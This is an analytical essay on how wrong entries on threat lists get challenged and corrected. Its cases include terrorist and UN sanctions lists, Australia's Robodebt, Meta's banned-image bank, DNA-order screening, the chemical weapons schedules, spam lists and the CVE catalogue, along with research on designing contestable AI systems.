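Challengers seem to need access to nonpublic material, because that is where they found most of the errors. Access isn't enough by itself, as the Israeli unit discovered. The Canadian advocates also had a judge who had to rule on their arguments and a government that had to disclose its evidence, rebut the advocates' arguments or lose the case. A review that ends in a memo can have the same effect only if someone has to answer the memo. The designator could have thirty days to accept the challenge or publish reasons for rejecting it, with a secret version for a cleared judge or committee if necessary. The entry could lapse if the designator didn't answer in time.

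A challenger's independence mainly affects whether they will say unwelcome things and whether anyone will believe them. Whoever designates the threat shouldn't choose the challenger, set their budget or decide whether to reappoint them. The Team B exercise also suggests that nobody should choose a challenger because of their known opinion about the answer.

In the removal-rate model, an advocate mostly raises the chance that a challenge succeeds. If people challenge 5% of wrong entries each year, and only 20% of those challenges succeed because the evidence is secret and nobody tests it, the removal rate is 1% and a wrong entry lasts 100 years on average. An advocate who raises the success rate to 50% raises the removal rate to 2.5% and cuts the average to 40 years. If the advocate must also contest a random tenth of the list each year, the challenge rate rises to about 15%, the removal rate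 rises to 7.5%, and the average falls to about 13 years. Most of the increase in the removal rate comes from making the review mandatory, because it then reaches people who never complained.

Good advocates will also win some cases they ought to lose. Tripling the challenge rate triples the number of real threats removed by mistake, and if the advocate's skill also doubles the error rate, the number becomes six times the original. For pathogens, scientists should therefore take a second look at any case the advocate wins before the pathogen comes off the list.

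A designator can check fairly easily whether its review has become a formality. Each year it could add a few fictitious files to the queue, some with a flaw that a careful reader should catch, such as a source who contradicts himself, and tell only an outside auditor which files are fictitious. If the challenger misses the flaws, the problem is skill, time or access. If the challenger finds them and the reviewing panel confirms the entries anyway, a better challenger won't fix the problem.

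## Building challenge into automated decisions

An advocate can contest a few hundred files a year, while software that applies a threat definition may decide that many cases in a minute. Designers have therefore tried to build ways of disputing decisions into the software and the offices that run it. Most of these help one person dispute one decision. If a DNA supplier releases a laboratory's order after an appeal but leaves the gene on its list, the software will stop the laboratory's next order for that gene too.

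Meta, which owns Facebook, did much the same with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software then removed posts that matched it. According to a 2022 decision by the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

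### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to find supposed welfare overpayments. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly gave income for the year. The method spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then had no work and claimed benefits until June. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The mistake was in the detection rule, since her declarations were correct and the legal test was sound.

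Officials used to ask the employer about a mismatch before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt they asked the recipient to explain it, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If the recipient didn't answer or couldn't prove her income, officials used the average. Shifting this work to recipients let the government increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Some recipients went to a tribunal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several more cases that year. The department complied each time and went on using the method for everyone else. The tribunal's first tier didn't publish its decisions, and they didn't bind the department in later cases. The department never appealed, which would have taken the question to a higher tier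 that did publish its rulings.

Lawyers then took cases to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. Deanna Amato sued a few months later, and the department dropped its claim against her too. But it had already taken her tax refund, and she kept the case going by asking for interest. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone.

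In 2020 the government went through its own records and began refunding people, including many who had never appealed. It also settled a class action and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a larger settlement on June 23, 2026.

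The new robodebt settlement is worth A$548.5 million. It includes A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for running the scheme and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. This is on top of more than A$1.8 billion from 2020. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, or roughly A$3,800 each, and robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The Department of Social Services expected the first payments before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). In August the company that had financed the lawsuit went to the appeals court over its own payout, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over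 payout*.

Even this remedy required people to come forward. The government had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, but according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who did not register by March 6, 2026, would get no compensation.

### Features, practices and feedback loops

Robodebt recipients could ask for a review, go to the tribunal or complain to an ombudsman, but nothing forced the department to rethink its method when they won. In *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kars Alfrink looks for ways to design contestability, or openness to dispute, into public AI systems. The book builds on a 2022 framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which has five features for the system and six practices for the people responsible for it.

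Built-in safeguards limit what the software can do alone. For example, a second program might check each decision and send disagreements to a person. Interactive controls let staff correct or override a result. Explanations give the customer the reason the software flagged an order and the supplier's justification for using that reason. Customers can request a review by someone with the authority to change the outcome. Outsiders get tools for examining the whole system, such as records of its past accuracy.

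The framework's practices begin before anyone writes code. Developers should assess possible harms and let the people affected argue over the design. They should test the system while building it, monitor it after release, train its users, and let independent bodies oversee it. Alfrink and colleagues drew these practices from a small set of academic papers, many of which included no practical tests, so the framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any item works.

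For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues showed Amsterdam civil servants a fictional video about cars that film the streets and use AI to spot trash. They then interviewed the civil servants and used the interviews to draw a diagram of five loops. In three of them, citizens contest a single decision, the development of the system, or the policy it carries out. The other two pool many appeals and report their common points to developers and to policy-makers. The city mostly supported appeals against single decisions and some public participation in design.

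One official said that when ten citizens make the same complaint, Amsterdam should consider that something might be wrong. But fixing the problem can be slow, because the city's contracts with outside suppliers typically run for three years and it often can't add a new requirement until the next tender. A fault discovered two months into a contract could last almost three years.

The city did better with its parking cameras, which photograph license plates and check whether the driver has paid. Alfrink reports that officials realized only after the launch that some drivers, such as those unloading at the curb, might deserve an exemption. The city then set up a web page where drivers could see the photographs and object. It also had inspectors look at the photographs before issuing a fine, which helps drivers who would never have complained.

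### A score for contestability

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to define contestability precisely enough to measure it. Their definition has two levels. At the explanation level, everyone with a stake in a decision must get an explanation that they can turn into a challenge, given their own skills and resources. At the system level, everyone must have at least one decision that they could challenge successfully. If d is the decision, c the challenge and A the system, success means that

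φ(c, d, A) = True

The function φ is true if the challenge corrects d or if it changes A, for instance through a new model or revised data. Under this definition, Carney's first ruling against Robodebt was a success, because it corrected the decision in front of him.

A combined measure adds three weighted terms:

Contest(A) = α × (explanation level) + β × (system level) + γ × (lowest success rate of any stakeholder)

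Using the lowest success rate of any group stops a company from using one group's successes to hide another's failures. But a high success rate may also mean that the system makes many mistakes, so it is an odd measure to maximize.

Moreira and colleagues offer a practical scale with eight properties. An assessor scores each property, divides the score by its maximum, multiplies the result by a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Their main example is a hospital system that checks chest X-rays for disease. The table compares this system with a hypothetical DNA supplier that explains every match, answers appeals quickly and pays for outside audits, but never changes its list.

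| Property | Weight | X-ray system | Hypothetical DNA supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Openness to challenges | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Safeguards for challengers | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Ease of challenge | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
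| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.848 |

The hospital loses points because patients can't start a challenge and only the IT staff can read the logs. The more ambitious of two sets of improvements would raise its score to 0.927. The DNA supplier already scores well, although it doesn't learn from appeals and so will keep blocking the same harmless gene indefinitely. It could reach 0.90 without fixing this if it got full marks on everything else.

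Moreira and colleagues allow for other weights, and they warn that individual complaints may not fix a systemic fault unless someone pools them. For a threat list, adaptivity should probably be a requirement for passing rather than a tenth of the score.

### Arguing with a black box

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. A supplier can explain a refusal by saying the order matched a listed gene. To justify the refusal, it must also show that the law or its own policy allows refusal for that reason. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for demanding justifications. The procedure works even if nobody can see inside the software, because the operator has to justify the result under agreed norms.

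The two sides take turns. The supplier first claims, without giving a reason, that it should refuse the order. The customer only has to assert the opposite to make the supplier give a reason. The supplier might then argue that the sequence matches a gene that contributes to disease. The customer can answer with a stronger argument for release, such as an exemption for licensed laboratories, or can dispute that the gene contributes to disease. Arguments eventually rest on observed facts, such as the letters in the order file, and these facts normally count as the strongest arguments. The side that runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses, and the outcome can create an obligation, for example to release the order.

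Customers may argue that the operator has put a norm into practice wrongly, so they can challenge the detection rule as well as the result. But in this design, appeals lead to local changes and third-party audits lead to broader ones, so a customer with a good argument for a broader change would still need an auditor to take it up.

If a computer is to help judge the dispute, the institution must also list in advance the kinds of argument and evidence it will accept. A designator that left scientific evidence off the list would exclude the laboratory's best argument, that the gene is harmless. Dignum and colleagues accept that people should be able to contest the list itself. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop of officials, engineers and lawyers, recommends the simpler protection of always letting people raise facts that matter under the legal standard, even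 if the software ignores them. The workshop's organizers also want to stop contractors from using trade secrets to obstruct challenges.

### Contesting alone and together

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision, then discussed a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. They thought individual challenges mainly serve the person who brings them and seldom change the system. They expected more from collective action, such as class actions, but felt it was underexplored in EU law. One warned that agencies that handled challenges properly would be "submerged by requests".

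The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts. Still, Robodebt fits what the experts said. Tribunal wins helped individuals, but ending the method required a test case backed by a legal aid office, and getting compensation required a class action.

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found through interviews that individuals' ability to contest a decision depends on others, including frontline officials and third parties. In a separate online experiment, explanations and a means of appeal made people see automated decisions as fairer. That is a good reason to offer appeals, but a designator could also use them to make people more content with a bad rule.

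*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) objects to much of this research, arguing that contesting is something people do together, so designers can't simply install it. People need to know how to object, and they need rules that make objecting legitimate and a reason to do it. Offices also need a culture in which staff can say that a system is wrong, much as they need one for whistleblowing. A designer will rarely conclude that a system shouldn't exist, since that would count as failure, and outsiders usually have no clear way to contest an agency's decision to buy it.

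Robodebt supports much of this criticism. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, and no software feature would have made their superiors follow that advice. But an official who wants to fix a rule needs records that show which decisions depended on it. Australia could refund people who never appealed because the department could find their debts.

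### How often appeals succeed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media and other online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. They must also handle complaints free of charge, and may not leave them entirely to software.

In early 2026 the European Commission reported that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. These figures include decisions made by people as well as by software. Platforms report billions of decisions a year, so users appeal a few percent at most. Very few users go on to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed about 1,800 cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

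As with petitions to the UN, people choose whether to appeal, so 30% isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole. The figures also don't show how often a reversal led to a new rule. The largest platforms have to assess and reduce the broader risks of their moderation systems, but they don't have to review a particular rule, however many decisions made under it are reversed on appeal.

Appeals can lead to better rules when someone is responsible for looking for improvements. In 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, which the platform's policy allowed for health purposes. Meta restored the post, but the Oversight Board still reviewed the case and recommended better detection. Meta improved its software, and over thirty days in 2023 the new version sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the old one would have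 removed. In the Colombian case, the Board recommended that Meta recheck any banned image when appeals against its removal often succeed.

### Legal rights in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, "express his or her point of view" and "contest the decision". If a national law authorizes the automation, that law must provide its own safeguards.

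The European Court of Justice has read the article fairly broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a company can't always avoid the article by leaving the final decision to a customer. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles the software applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the contract exception easier to use while keeping the right to contest.

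Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person made the final decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* treats it as an extension of the right to contest, but Article 86 grants only an explanation. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that year postponed most duties for these systems until December 2027, so organizations may have few records to base an explanation on until then.

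The two articles are of limited use for challenging threat definitions. They protect individuals, so a university laboratory whose order is blocked can't rely on the GDPR. Both laws exempt national security, and police work has its own data protection rules. A person who wins under Article 22 may get a new decision, but the article doesn't require the company to change its rule.

### Where the definition sits

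How hard a rule is to change depends partly on where engineers have put it.

A trained classifier stores the definition in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2025 Anthropic described such filters for dangerous requests, including those about chemical weapons. Engineers write down what the filter should block and allow, an AI model generates examples, and the filter learns from them. A critic can dispute a sentence in the written rules, but changing it doesn't affect the filter until the engineers generate new examples and retrain it. Nobody can check the result by reading the weights, and retraining may also change decisions unrelated to the complaint.

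OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models released in October 2025. The models read the operator's written policy each time they classify something, and give their reasoning along with the verdict. An operator can therefore revise the policy in minutes, and outsiders can propose different wording if they can see it. But each decision takes more time and computing power than it would with a small classifier, and OpenAI said a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still do better on complex risks.

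A model may also fail to follow the text. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to apply several policies to the same input and get every one right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded about 46% of the time. If a supplier changes "may contribute to disease" to "contributes to disease", the model could keep flagging the same orders because of what it has learned about danger.

The effect of changing an external list, such as a database of genes or a bank of images, is much easier to predict, because deleting an entry should affect only the cases that match it.

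| Where the definition sits | Cost of a revision | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New examples, retraining and a full retest | Run the new model on many cases, including unrelated ones |
| Policy text | Minutes to edit, but more computing for every decision | Read the wording, then run it on past cases |
| External list | Minutes per entry, plus the time for copies to update | Compare the two lists and the cases that match the difference |

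If people are likely to dispute part of a definition, it makes sense to keep that part in a list or a text. But a designator can also broaden such a rule in minutes without anyone noticing, so every version should have a date, an author and a stated reason. If publishing the text would help someone evade the rule, an outside auditor can keep the history.

### From a won appeal to a new rule

An operator has to start with its logs to connect appeals with rule changes. For each decision, the log should record the case, the list entry or policy passage that decided it, and the versions of the list, policy and software in use. When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should add the reason, because a typing error in a customer's address calls for a different correction from a harmless gene on the list.

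The operator can then pool appeals by entry. Suppose 10% of appeals normally succeed, and the operator reviews any entry if at least five of its first ten appeals succeed. The rule would needlessly trigger a review for about 0.16% of ordinary entries with ten appeals. If 80% of appeals against an entry succeed, the chance of a review is over 99%. Meta's cartoon would almost certainly have reached the limit within its first ten appeals, and 205 more people would not have had to wait for the Oversight Board.

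Reaching the limit should start a review, not automatically remove the entry. Otherwise someone could place a series of harmless orders that resemble a dangerous gene, win the appeals, and get the gene off the list. The reviewer also needs the power to change the rule and a deadline for either changing it or explaining why not, like a designator answering an advocate.

Before adopting a new rule, the operator should run the old and new rules on logged cases and look at each decision that changes. If 300 randomly chosen cases show no new errors, the rate of new errors is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for parking fines, but not for screening DNA orders for pathogens, because a random sample will hardly ever include a dangerous order. A DNA supplier would also need to test the new rule on known dangerous sequences, including disguised ones, and the rule should catch all of them.

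The same re-run finds people who never complained. Suppose a wrong entry has blocked 1,000 customers, 2% appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed. Appeals alone help 14 people. If the operator corrects the entry and goes back through its log, it can contact the other 986. Some will have abandoned their experiments by then, but they can at least reorder.

Pooling works only if some people appeal. When a rule mostly affects people who don't know their rights or can't find old payslips, the count may never reach five. The operator should therefore have someone review a random sample of uncontested decisions and count the mistakes in the same way. Keeping enough detail to do this creates a security risk, since a log of everyone's DNA orders would be valuable to a thief or a spy. The operator can reduce that risk by encrypting the log and deleting old cases, but it can't re-run a deleted case.

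A correction also has to reach every copy of the rule, including those in benchtop DNA machines. The operator could force updates by making each copy expire after thirty days, but a machine in a laboratory with a poor connection might then stop working.

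## Plural and rotating drafting bodies

Petitions, reviews and appeals mostly leave the next draft of a threat definition to the office that wrote the last one. A designer can instead divide the drafting among several people or offices, or hand it to new people every few years. Four arrangements do this, and they differ in who can keep a wrong entry in place.

| Design | Example | Who can keep a wrong entry in place |
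|---|---|---|
| One body with many members | A sanctions committee of fifteen states | However many members the voting rule requires |
| One body whose members rotate | The ten elected seats on the UN Security Council | The same number, but the people change |
| Several bodies that must all agree | A British terrorism ban, which needs the Home Secretary and both houses of Parliament | Any one of the bodies |
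| Several bodies with separate lists | National terrorist lists or rival spam filters | Each body, on its own list |

Institutions can combine plural membership, rotation and vetoes. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, replaces ten of them in turn, and can't adopt a resolution if any of the five permanent members votes against it.

### Three drafters

Suppose three drafters consider a harmless group, and each would wrongly list it 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three wrongly list it only 0.1% of the time (0.1³), and a majority does so 2.8% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the error rate stays at 10% under any voting rule. Partial copying is nearly as harmful to a majority vote, which is wrong 8.2% of the time if each follower copies the first drafter half the time and otherwise judges independently.

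Requiring unanimity, however, makes wrong entries harder to remove. If each of three drafters independently has an 80% chance of voting to strike a wrong entry, a majority will vote to strike it about 90% of the time, but all three will do so only about 51% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong listing, independent | Wrong listing, followers copy half the time | Wrong listing, followers always copy | Wrong entry struck, independent |
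|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drafter decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 8.2% | 10% | 90% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 3.0% | 10% | 51% |

Adding drafters can therefore reduce the number of wrong entries added but make them harder to remove. To compare these effects, suppose that 200 harmless groups are considered for listing each year and that 5% of the wrong entries are challenged annually. A single drafter adds 20 wrong entries a year and removes 4% of those on the list, so the total settles at 500. Three independent drafters who must all agree to add or remove an entry add one wrong entry every five years. Each stays for 39 years on average, which is awful for the group concerned, but the list contains only about eight wrong entries at a time.

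Now suppose two other drafters copy the first when they list a group, but someone has to persuade each of them separately to remove it. They add 20 wrong entries a year, as the single drafter does, and the number of wrong entries settles near 780. This combination is plausible because an agency can copy a name in an afternoon but may need its own lawyers and minister to drop one.

Requiring unanimity also means missing more real threats. If each of three drafters recognizes a real threat 90% of the time, all three do so only 73% of the time, while a majority does so 97% of the time. For most lists, a majority vote both to add and to remove looks like a reasonable compromise, as long as the drafters don't copy one another.

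### Ten temporary members and five permanent ones

Each January, five of the Security Council's ten elected members give up their seats. In June 2026 the General Assembly chose Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe to replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, according to Xinhua's *5 countries elected non-permanent members to UN Security Council* (2026). Two years after any listing, ten of the fifteen governments that approved it have left the Council. The other five, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, are permanent members.

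Suppose a committee of fifteen governments, five of them permanent members, has approved a wrong entry. A government that approved it has a 20% chance of voting to remove it, because that means admitting a mistake, while a newcomer has an 80% chance. If the members vote independently, the chance of a majority for removal is about 0.4% with all fifteen original members and 84% once ten have been replaced. If removal needs all fifteen votes, the chance is about 3 in 100,000 even with the newcomers, because each of the five permanent members still has to agree. Rotation can therefore make removal likely under majority voting but not under consensus, which is the rule for most removals from UN lists outside the Ombudsperson's procedure.

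Elected members also usually chair the sanctions committees, where they handle requests to add and remove names. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025) made Denmark's ambassador chair of the committee on ISIL and Al-Qaida, with Russia and Sierra Leone as vice-chairs. The note is dated May 29, and the appointments ended on December 31.

Under the Security Council's working methods, members should try to settle the next year's chairs by October 1. They have never met that target, according to Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026). The elected members propose a full set of chairs, which the permanent members have to approve. Everyone treats the set as a package, so a dispute over one committee delays all the others.

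In 2026 the main dispute was over the Iran committee. Western members say that the UN sanctions on Iran and the committee were restored in 2025 under the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal. China and Russia say the sanctions ended permanently on October 18, 2025, and they refused any package of appointments that included the committee. Colombia, as mediator, suggested appointing the Iran committee's chair separately. Most members agreed, including Western ones who had opposed splitting the package. China and Russia did not, because the plan required a meeting of a committee they don't recognize.

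The UN Security Council's committees still had no chairs on August 19, when the elected members and the five about to join them called the delay the longest in the Council's history (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members*, 2026). An analyst at the International Crisis Group saw the delay as Russian retaliation for the return of the Iran sanctions (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, complained that Western members wouldn't reconsider sanctions on countries such as North Korea and South Sudan, even though, he said, the original reasons had lost relevance. His complaint is about lock-in and may be right in some cases, but leaving the committees without chairs doesn't help anyone review those sanctions. The two sides were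 no closer on September 17, when Russia and China vetoed an extension for the Iran committee's expert panel (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

Meanwhile the member holding the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, did the chairs' most urgent work. Presidents processed requests for new listings and exemptions, and held some meetings on expert reports. They left much of the rest undone, partly because some members thought that carrying on as normal would reduce the pressure to agree. China, which was president in May, declined to circulate a report on the Iran committee's work, and Colombia circulated it in June. The Al-Qaida list still changed. The three Syrians came off it in October, and on November 20 the committee amended 81 entries, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee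 Amends 81 Entries* (2026). But an amendment usually corrects a spelling or adds a passport number, and the person stays on the list.

The Council has also become more divided. It adopted 84% of its resolutions unanimously from 2014 to 2023, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council in 2026* (2026), but only 61% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026. As divisions grow, a consensus rule that seemed workable when written can come to block nearly every decision, even if nobody amends it.

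Security Council Report discusses several remedies, including allotting the chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or a random draw. Governments would then have less to bargain over, though some might get committees they have no interest in or staff for. A milder remedy would let chairs keep their posts as long as their countries are on the Council. Denmark stayed on the Council through 2026, so under that rule the Al-Qaida committee would have had an experienced chair all year.

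### National terrorist lists

*An Assessment of Variation in National Processes* (Sterman, Salyk-Virk and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 60 of 196 countries had labeled some group as terrorist. *Introducing a new dataset on Designated Terrorist Organizations (DTO)* (Tominaga, Lee and Lyu, 2022) counted 281 groups that at least one government or international body had designated, and 223 other active groups that none had. The lists mostly grow. *Introducing the Proscription of Armed Actors Dataset* (Lundgren, Janson and Lundqvist, 2025) recorded 884 listings of armed groups by 18 designators from 1979 to 2022, and only 55 removals.

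Agreement among national terrorist lists is weaker evidence that a group belongs on them when governments follow one another's listings instead of judging independently. El Masri and Phillips (2021), in *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation*, compared the lists of the European Union, India, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States, using data on hundreds of militant groups from 1970 to 2016, including many that nobody had listed. The severity of a group's methods and targets explained little, and even suicide attacks had no robust link with listing. Most of the designators tended to follow the American list. *The Determinants of Terrorist Listing*, which covers 35 countries, found that governments tend to list groups with a record of attacking their domestic interests, but are also more likely to list a group once their allies have, even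 if it poses no direct threat to them.

Allies that share intelligence can arrive at the same listing without careless copying, since two governments with the same good evidence ought to agree. But shared intelligence can be wrong, and five listings based on one informant provide about as much support as one. A designator could show which of its listings are independent by recording, for each entry, whether it has its own evidence or relied on someone else's listing.

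Other governments followed Washington's terrorist listings less closely in 2025. The United States added twelve Latin American criminal groups, including the Sinaloa Cartel, to its list of foreign terrorist organizations, but most other countries did not follow, according to *The end of US-led global counter-terrorism* (Phillips, 2025). Canada listed some of them, apparently under threat of tariffs. By September 2025, Britain and Canada each listed eight far-right groups, while the main American list had none. Phillips thinks most governments don't regard drug gangs as terrorists. If so, separate lists worked as their defenders hope, because other countries did not automatically adopt one government's new and much broader definition of "terrorist".

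Separate lists can also diverge for reasons unrelated to evidence. Sterman and colleagues describe how the United States and Iran have each designated parts of the other's government, partly in retaliation for earlier designations. Norway had a better reason to diverge. In 2006 it stopped aligning with the EU's list and followed only the UN's, because it wanted to be able to talk to armed groups the EU had banned.

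Separate lists protect a wrongly accused group less than they appear to. If three governments each have an independent 10% chance of listing a harmless group, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. Large international banks check customers against several lists, so the strictest government may in practice decide for the rest. The group has to win in every country to clear its name fully, so the 51% figure applies again. The People's Mojahedin was removed from Britain's list four years before it was removed from America's.

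### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that member states must declare and open to inspection. The members didn't change the lists until November 2019. By then, Russian agents had used a Novichok nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok family, and scientists had known about it since the 1990s, but none of these agents was on the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of them. Russia made a rival proposal, and after a year of bargaining the members adopted versions of both by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020.

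The amendment procedure probably helped the treaty's 193 members agree, which they could easily have failed to do. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change to the schedules, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the members, which tries for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, so a single state can delay a change but can't block it.

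The treaty also depends less on its lists than most systems do. Its main definition, the general-purpose criterion, covers all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The schedules were out of date and omitted Novichoks at the time of the Salisbury attack. This weakened inspections, but the attack still broke the treaty. Using chlorine as a weapon in Syria was also a violation, although chlorine has never been on the schedules because industry uses so much of it.

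Software mostly can't apply a criterion based on purpose, although inspectors and diplomats can do so slowly. A program at a DNA supplier receives a DNA sequence and perhaps a customer's address, so it has to work from a list or a score. The supplier therefore needs people to apply the broader criterion to orders that the program can't resolve.

The members have found it easier to soften a listing's effects than to remove an entry. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on the strictest schedule, and the treaty required 30 days' notice before anyone sent it abroad, even though laboratories need tiny amounts to test seafood. A 1999 rule change let laboratories send up to five milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes without the wait, while the poison stayed on the schedule. Most designators could copy this approach, since it corrects the harm without anyone having to call the original listing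 a mistake.

### Lists that users choose

Mail server operators can choose among several lists of suspected spammers, combine them, or ignore them all. If a list blocks too much legitimate mail, they can stop using it immediately. National terrorist lists don't risk losing users this way, because banks are legally required to use them.

The target of a listing can't switch lists, though, and some targets sue. The American email marketer e360 Insight sued the spam-list publisher Spamhaus in Illinois and won $11.7 million in 2006, after Spamhaus, which is based abroad, stopped defending the case. An appeals court threw out that sum and in 2011 reduced the final award to three dollars because e360 had failed to prove its losses.

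*Enigma v. Malwarebytes* raised a harder problem because the listing company and its target sold competing products. In 2016 the security software company Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's programs as "potentially unwanted." Enigma said Malwarebytes did this to hurt a rival. A trial judge dismissed the case under a 1996 law that shields companies that provide filtering tools. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the law doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 the court added that calling software "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim that a court may test, while "potentially unwanted" is an opinion.

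These rulings give an honest competitor some protection, but they also encourage vague labels. A company that calls a program "malicious" may have to prove it, so its lawyers will prefer a phrase nobody can disprove. Customers then learn less about why the software blocked the program, and the program's maker has less to argue against.

Competition among lists also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In 2010 the security company Kaspersky made 20 harmless files and deliberately labeled ten of them as malicious on VirusTotal, a site where many antivirus products scan the same file. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies' products were flagging those ten files. A user who saw 15 warnings would naturally have taken them as strong evidence, although they all came from one false label. The experiment was small and Kaspersky had an interest in exposing its rivals, but any group of organizations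 that list threats could run the same test on itself by planting a few false entries.

### One catalogue, hundreds of authors

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it consistently. The American non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999 with US government funding. More than 400 organizations, mostly software companies and security groups, can now add entries, each within its own scope.

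The catalogue's many authors don't check one another, so this only resembles plural drafting. Each entry normally has one author, so if each author is wrong 10% of the time, about 10% of the entries will be wrong. Having many authors speeds up the catalogue and brings in people who know the software, but corrections have to come through disputes.

Anyone who thinks an entry is wrong can take it to the organization that assigned the number, then to the body that supervises that organization. The reviewers can correct the entry, reject it, or mark it "disputed" and leave it in place. In August 2023 an entry appeared for a bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that the project had fixed about four years earlier. A US government database scored it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said it was an ordinary bug with no security risk and asked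 for the entry to be rejected. The reviewers marked it as disputed instead, and the database lowered its score to 3.3.

A "disputed" mark is a good idea for threat lists in general. Adding one takes much less agreement than removing an entry, and it warns users that the evidence is weak. Its effect depends on the software that reads the list. A company's scanner may ignore the mark and keep flagging the flaw for repair, and a bank's program might freeze the account of someone whose listing was under challenge.

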